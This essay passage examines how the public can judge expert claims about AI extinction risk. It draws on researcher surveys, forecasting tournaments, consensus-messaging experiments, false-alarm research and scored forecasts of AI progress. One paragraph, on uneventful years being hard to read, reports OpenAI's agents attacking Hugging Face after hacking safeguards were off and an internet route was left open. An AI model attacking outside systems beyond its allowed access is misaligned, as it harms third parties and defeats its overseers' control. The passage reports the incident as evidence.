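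For the main question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, and some very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

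Of these researchers, 68.3% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So a listener can't tell from a researcher's excitement about AI whether that researcher also thinks it might kill everyone.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. Worried researchers might have been more likely to reply, which would have raised the figure. In its *FAQ*, a reply to critics published in October 2025, the organisation says that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. It also looked at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm, and their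 median was also 5%.

This is a good answer to the charge that alarmed researchers skewed the result. But the result is hard to interpret, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. Many may have chosen 5% as a safe way to say that something seems unlikely but not absurd.

There are other signs that the researchers were guessing. AI Impacts asked some of them a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Forecasts of progress also shifted with the question. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

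AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends a more modest use of them, as evidence that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. The survey supports that conclusion well, since thousands of people who thought the danger was zero are unlikely to have given non-zero answers out of a preference for round numbers or confusion over the wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part in its survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects.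 He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly.

His complaint about the assumption applies to only part of the survey. The question behind the 5% figure is about "future AI advances" and doesn't require respondents to assume that such a machine will exist. His doubt about the quality of the answers is harder to dismiss, especially since, by AI Impacts' own figures, thinking about the subject made little difference to the median. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who answered the survey and regretted it, complained that it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon's warning.

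An outsider might also ask who paid for the survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has grown more concerned about AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts also publishes its questions, which protects a suspicious reader better than Grace's reply does. Anyone can see that the wording covers disempowerment as well as extinction, although headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. AI Impacts suspects that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind.

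### How another survey produced the opposite headline

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers who had posted papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, which it thought hid how uncertain and varied researchers' views were. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, wrote, "Our survey suggests not".

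The 5% is the typical researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, while the 3% is the share of researchers who worry about catastrophe most. Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but all worry most about fake news. AI Impacts would report that the median researcher sees a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the London team would report that no researcher worries about it most. Both reports would be accurate, and a newspaper could present either as what the experts really think.

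Researchers may worry most about a harm that is already happening and still think that a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of attention. Answers to the open question don't distinguish these researchers from those who think extinction is a fantasy.

The open-ended question does have an advantage over the probability question because it didn't suggest extinction to respondents. If most AI researchers had been seriously worried about extinction, far more than 3.4% would have written about it. But no other worry dominated either. The most common answer, malicious use of AI, came from 10.6%.

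The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and had further categories for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment. The percentages can't be added together, because one answer could go into up to three categories, but several of the categories describe parts of the power-seeking argument. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

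Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% complained about hype. Among those who did not think it was inevitable, the figures were 1% and 10%. Researchers probably disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

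Researchers who answered the London survey may not be typical. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis used only 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate by this measure. But the two surveys asked different things, so a high response rate would not have reconciled their results.

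In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found their respondents divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. If both results are representative, opinion has shifted a long way. But "slowing or stopping" combines two policies, and Dario Amodei supports the first and rejects the second. An outsider would want to see the original questionnaire, the number of people invited and the share who chose each option before quoting the majority as a consensus. Researchers could also favour slowing down because they are worried about jobs, without expecting a catastrophe.

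### Whether the disagreement comes from ignorance

Some people who warn about AI think that the researchers who disagree with them have never studied their argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people, two thirds of them academics, how well they knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the premise that power is useful for almost any goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

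People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, because someone already frightened of AI has more reason to read about it. Field's respondents included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The sample was so small that they alone could have produced much of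 the pattern.

Field also had some respondents read a short warning about AI, such as one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while others read an ordinary news story. The warnings made little difference. Reading a few pages is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, a clear explanation from a respected colleague should have had some visible effect. The deficit model seems to explain experts' doubts no better than it explains the public's.

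Field found more agreement on a different question. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. The figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. A person can consistently think the danger is exaggerated and still want the people who build AI to take it seriously.

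Even long discussion between well-informed people may not produce agreement. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent results in earlier forecasting competitions. They spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

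The AI risk specialists and the superforecasters each had a likely source of error that members of the group shared. People who choose to specialise in the dangers of AI usually think the dangers are large before they start. Superforecasters have learned to start from how often similar things have happened, which works well in most forecasting competitions but offers little guidance about an unprecedented event. Asking more people from either group would not have helped much, because they would probably have made the same error.

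The institute later brought 22 of the most and least worried people together for eight weeks, as Josh Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups were much closer about what might happen over the next thousand years, so part of their disagreement was about how soon AI could end badly rather than whether it could.

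### Telling people that experts agree

A consensus message states what share of experts accept a claim. Most experiments on such messages are about climate change, a topic on which many people underestimate how much scientists agree.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden et al., 2015) proposed that when people learn that 97% of climate scientists think human-caused climate change is happening, they first raise their estimate of scientific agreement. In this theory, the higher estimate makes them more likely to believe in climate change, to attribute it to people and to worry about it, all of which increases their support for action. Among 1,104 Americans, the message raised the estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points.

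In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and found that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from people who hadn't in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. A chain of correlations linked people's estimates of agreement to these attitudes, but Kahan argued that this didn't show that the message had changed them.

The largest international test partly supports both sides. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, had 10,527 participants. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of scientific agreement by nearly half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for one sentence. It strengthened their own beliefs much less, by no more than a tenth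 of a standard deviation, and did not directly increase support for public action. A longer version, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, did no better.

Telling people that most doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines led more of them to get vaccinated. Early in 2021, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 members of the public, 90% underestimated that share, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers told a random part of this sample the true figures and followed everyone for nine months. *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2022) reports that the information raised vaccination by about four percentage points and that the difference lasted.

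Four points is modest, but few short messages change what people do months later. The Czech message had the advantage of correcting a very large mistake and reporting the views of thousands of ordinary doctors, possibly including the listener's own. If a ministry had instead announced that experts supported vaccination, listeners would have had to trust the ministry.

In the 27-country test, messages about scientists' agreement worked better on people with low trust in climate scientists. These people had underestimated the agreement more, so they had more to learn. Correcting their estimate also doesn't require much trust, because someone can accept that 97% of scientists believe something and still think the scientists are wrong.

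Telling people that experts agree can backfire with those who actively distrust the experts. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on human-caused warming. This generally raised acceptance of human-caused warming among Australians who supported free markets, but lowered it among the Americans who supported them most strongly. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. As in Nguyen's echo chambers, a listener who expects scientists to coordinate their claims can take their agreement as proof that they do. This reaction seems uncommon, but it would matter for AI, where people like David Sacks already suspect the companies of forming a cartel.

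### What an honest message about AI could say

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so it would be false to tell the public that they agree it will or that they agree it won't. The climate and vaccine messages worked because experts did agree and people hadn't noticed. It may be hard to persuade people by citing experts in any case, since an appeal to expert opinion did worst when researchers tested several arguments for AI risk on the public.

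A message could still correct two opposite mistakes. Some people think that only cranks and salesmen worry about extinction, but half of the AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Others think that the experts expect extinction, when most of them considered such an outcome unlikely and few name it as their main worry about AI. The message should give the survey's date, because it is now three years old, and should say "AI researchers" rather than "experts", because they had no special knowledge of war or biology.

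AI researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues found broad support for giving higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and most respondents in Field's much smaller sample thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. "Most AI researchers want more work on safety" therefore represents the consensus more fairly than any statement about doom. Suspicious listeners may still see self-interest when researchers call for more research.

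A better message would need a better survey. The Czech doctors answered through their own professional body, whose members treat patients and didn't sell the vaccine. A computing society could ask all its members the same few questions every year, some open-ended and some asking for probabilities, and publish the answers by field, employer and source of funding. Outsiders could then see whether people who work for AI companies, sell chips or take money from safety donors answer differently from people who don't. Similar answers across these groups would be far more useful than another thousand signatures.

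## Failed predictions, false alarms and claims of rapid progress

Even a much better survey would only record what experts believe, and experts have believed many things that turned out to be false. Goldman thought an expert's past accuracy might be the best evidence a novice can get. Many people who dismiss warnings about AI apply this test. They point out that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, and that other confident predictions by people who work in AI have failed.

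### The argument from past failures

Six days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the science writer Philip Ball published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). According to its subheading, most predictions by people who work in AI "have been wrong". Ball thought Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where his "more than 10%" came from. The figure seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He also mocked Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. That forecast may well fail, but it is too early to tell.

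In October, Ball added in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the warnings were "nothing new", because Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had given them years earlier. Robbins (2026) goes back much further, beginning *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* with an Archbishop of York who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares the fear of superintelligence with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. *The Rage of the AI Guy*, by deBoer, answers the objection that AI researchers know more than earlier prophets by saying that every earlier prophet also claimed to be smarter than the ones before.

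Some heterodox readers see global warming as the latest false prophecy, as in The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026). This is a bad example, because when Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, 14 were about right after adjusting for actual greenhouse gas emissions.

The record of AI insiders is worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, once claimed that nanotechnology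 would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

### Failed predictions and prevented disasters

Three precedents come up again and again, and they differ in what went wrong.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people in that decade, but far fewer than that, and the world's death rate continued to fall. One reason was that farmers were planting new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain. The new wheat was already spreading when the book came out, and Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his admirers can't defend the prediction by saying that the world acted to avoid the disaster.

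The year-2000 computer bug is a mixed case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had fixed properly miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also avoided serious trouble. This was partly because they had fewer old systems and used software that others had already repaired, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The repairs almost certainly prevented many failures, though the collapse that the gloomiest forecasters predicted might not have happened even without them.

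In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring this up when an AI company calls a model dangerous. But OpenAI had said that it was unsure and wanted time to find out, and had not predicted a disaster. Machine-written spam did become common a few years later, when better models were available. The episode is a good reason to doubt a company's alarm about a particular model, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models.

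When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it, or the prediction may have been wrong. Showing that people prevented it requires identifying what they did and finding evidence that it made a difference. Such evidence exists for the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans would destroy ozone, and a hole later appeared over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases. Scientists have since measured the gases declining and the ozone slowly recovering.

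A few uneventful years of AI would be harder to interpret. If no model does serious harm, people who warned of it will credit precautions such as OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and doubters will say there was never any danger. Accidents provide some evidence of what happens without precautions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blamed OpenAI's security. She may be right that ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack, but the attack also gave outsiders a rare look at what such a model does without them.

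### What a failed forecast of extinction proves

A danger with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe will not cause one 19 times out of 20. Suppose experts had warned of ten separate dangers of this kind over the past century. The chance that none of them caused a catastrophe would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten false alarms in a row would therefore be the most likely result even if the experts had judged every risk perfectly.

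If 200 failed prophecies had each had a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would fail would have been less than 1 in 25,000. A listener can safely conclude that prophecies like those on the Wikipedia list have much less than a 5% chance of coming true. But many of the people who made them relied on scripture or astrology and named a date with complete confidence. Their failures are evidence against AI researchers' warnings only to the extent that AI researchers reason in the same way. They are stronger evidence against someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 than against Hubinger, who thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive the next decade.

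Lists of failed extinction forecasts are bound to mislead because nobody would survive to add a correct one. Every forecast on such a list will have failed, however good the forecasters were. Warnings of smaller disasters make a fairer record because people survive to check them, and some were right. Engineers warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, as one did in 2005, and public health experts predicted a pandemic long before 2020.

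Hubinger puts the risk over the next decade at roughly 10%, and a safe decade would be only weak evidence against that figure. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1%. If a listener considers the two figures equally likely to be right, and everyone is still alive in 2036, the listener's confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50% to about 47%.

Outsiders can learn more from forecasts of lesser harms. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050, and the median member of the public put it at 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Experts who expected such an event gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, soon enough for most people alive today to see whether it does.

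### What false alarms cost

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Most research on how people react to false alarms concerns the weather. In the United States, about three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. The obvious explanation is that residents had learned to ignore the warnings. The study adjusted for other differences between places, but it can't rule out that it missed one.

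Survey results are less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who *believed* the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would act on the next one. These beliefs depended only partly on what had happened where they lived. A false alarm may therefore damage trust far more if everyone notices it than if few people do. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation alarm has gone off by mistake so often that when the mayor drives up to the evacuation site, he finds that "nobody's coming up", according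 to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* in Nautilus.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured the effect more directly in an experiment where students ran an imaginary company that kept roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, while failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer aid that followed this policy recommended salt on 45 nights, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. When a more cautious aid gave nine more false alarms, students trusted it less, followed it less and lost money. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the effect as moderate.

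Students followed the advice significantly better when they were told the probability of frost, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. A mild morning does not prove that a forecast of a 30% chance of frost was wrong. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* found in two further experiments that people also trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

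The arithmetic of road salting applies to any warning of a costly disaster. If a precaution costs a hundredth of what the disaster would, it is worth taking at a 1% risk, and 99 out of 100 warnings at that level will be false alarms. If a listener expects good warnings about AI catastrophe to come true most of the time, only warnings that come too late will meet that standard.

But the weather studies involve a single source that warns repeatedly about one kind of event. Warnings about AI come from many people, and it isn't obvious whose mistakes should count against whom. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is a reason to trust his dates less, but hardly a reason to trust Hubinger less, and Ehrlich's famine predictions are not a reason to distrust either of them about AI. Most listeners don't track each person's record separately, though, and someone who hears "scientists warn" every few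 years may treat all scientists as a single unreliable source.

### Scoring both sides on what AI can do

Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophe, because they can usually be checked within a few years. The 2022 tournament described earlier, in which AI specialists ended up far more worried about extinction than superforecasters, also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 that came due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%,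 and superforecasters 9.7%.

This result favors the worried participants, but they overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Correctly predicting the mathematics medal is some reason to trust a person's forecasts about next year's AI models, but very little reason to trust their forecasts about whether those models will kill anyone.

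People who expect fast progress and fear its consequences might exaggerate how fast AI is moving. Outsiders can check this using a survey from the end of 2024. The organisers recruited 421 people, mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter about AI. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

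| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research engineering (1 = a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

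These forecasters' predictions were close on most of the tests and, if anything, too cautious. They expected far more public alarm than there was. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting ten. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

Forecasts can also go out of date almost immediately. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long a human expert would take. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

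Enthusiasts have also made wrong predictions, usually by naming dates that were too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole.

Sceptics have more often been wrong about what AI could never do. In a 2022 podcast Yann LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models released within about a year got such questions right. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams and bet that no AI would be getting A's on most of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. Caplan's prediction could be proved wrong, which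 makes it more useful to an outsider than a remark that AI doesn't really understand anything.

### Economists, AI staff, forecasters and the public

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it does most mental and physical work better than people.

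On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. All the groups thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than slow progress. Opinions varied more within each group than between groups. Among the AI company staff and policy researchers, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ranged from about 17% to 60%.

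Economists and AI experts differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year by mid-century and the median AI expert expected 5.3%, compared with about 2.4% now. Even 5.3% is far below the explosive growth that some people in the industry talk about. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI.

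The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished it. Those who did may have had an unusual interest in AI. The answers also predate most of the progress of 2026. But they suggest that an outsider who trusts economists and distrusts AI companies should still expect AI to improve a lot.

Claims of rapid progress matter to arguments about catastrophe because experts think the danger depends on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it was rapid.

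### What an outsider can check without trusting anyone

The simplest way to check claims of rapid progress is to use the models. A heart surgeon can ask about a difficult case she has already treated, and a teacher can have a model mark essays he has already marked. Someone who saves a dozen such questions, preferably ones whose answers aren't on the internet, and tries them on new models every few months for a year will learn more about how fast AI is improving at their own work than they could from a headline. They won't learn much about a model's goals or about unreleased models, and a free version may be well behind the best one on sale.

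Computer-checked proofs allow a much stricter test. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson covered them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids both have an enormous number of terms, but a well-known shortcut lets a computer calculate the determinant quickly. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, called this "for now, the most important computational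 complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. Anyone can download Lean and run the check. The result doesn't depend on whether the company is honest or about to sell shares, or on whether the person running the check understands the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in the file is VP ≠ VNP, but thousands of mathematicians outside the companies can do that, and finding a mistake would make any of them famous. Outsiders have to trust the companies about how much people helped the AI. Even so, these proofs make it hard to maintain that AI only repeats what people have already written.

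A machine can check whether a proof is right, but most of the evidence for the rapid-gains argument can't be checked this way. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is an estimate about work inside one company, and nobody outside can rerun the tasks or judge whether they were typical. The report also includes less impressive numbers, such as a 25% success rate at writing the code that serves models to users, and a company that only wanted to impress people might have left those out.

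The public can't yet fully check some recent claims of progress in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) didn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. Publishing the methods could help criminals, but withholding them leaves a reader who suspects the companies of exaggerating with nothing to examine. Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency employs people who can judge such a claim, and it isn't trying to attract investors. Its confirmation is nearly as good as a proof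 for someone who distrusts AI companies but not the British government. It adds little for people who distrust both, who will have to wait until cryptographers can study the weaknesses in public.

### Why steady doubling surprises people

People tend to underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed volunteers the first few numbers in a series that grew this way and asked them to estimate a later one. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to guess less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

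In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the length of task AI can complete, which METR uses to measure AI progress, was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 3 hours in four months. Someone who then expected the same 1.5-hour gain every four months would be assuming linear growth. The table shows how far off that forecast would be after three years, and what would happen if the doubling took eight months instead.

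| Months from the start | Straight line | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 | 6 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 10.5 hours | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| 36 | 15 hours | 34 hours | 768 hours |

If the length of work a system can do on its own grows by a steady amount, the prediction is about two days' work, compared with more than four months' work if it doubles every four months. The two predictions differ only by a factor of two after the first year, so a person can go on assuming steady growth for some time before noticing the mistake.

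This bias might explain some of the forecasts. In the survey that opened in April, the median member of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2037, and the median expert by 2030. If the length of task AI could manage kept doubling every four months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. But the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, since nothing doubles for ever. As the table shows, a fairly small change in the doubling time also makes an enormous difference after three years. Listeners who know about exponential growth bias should be more careful about dismissing a fast forecast, but they shouldn't believe every extrapolation.

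### Two views published on the same day

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, published one of the most aggressive forecasts yet. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

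The group's dates have changed a lot. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates. Three months later they jumped. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but this jump depended heavily on one new estimate. METR had calculated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, a range wide enough to support very different dates.

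Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a different view that day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They don't deny that AI is improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulator and work out who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at verifiable tasks, such as proofs, and how well it does at open-ended ones.

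Their argument is strongest for the economy, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues questioned would mostly agree with it. It is weaker for AI research, which takes place in a few companies that are eager to adopt their own products and answer to few regulators. Open-ended tasks matter more there. If AI can write a flawless proof but can't tell which experiment is worth running, the speed of research will still depend on people.

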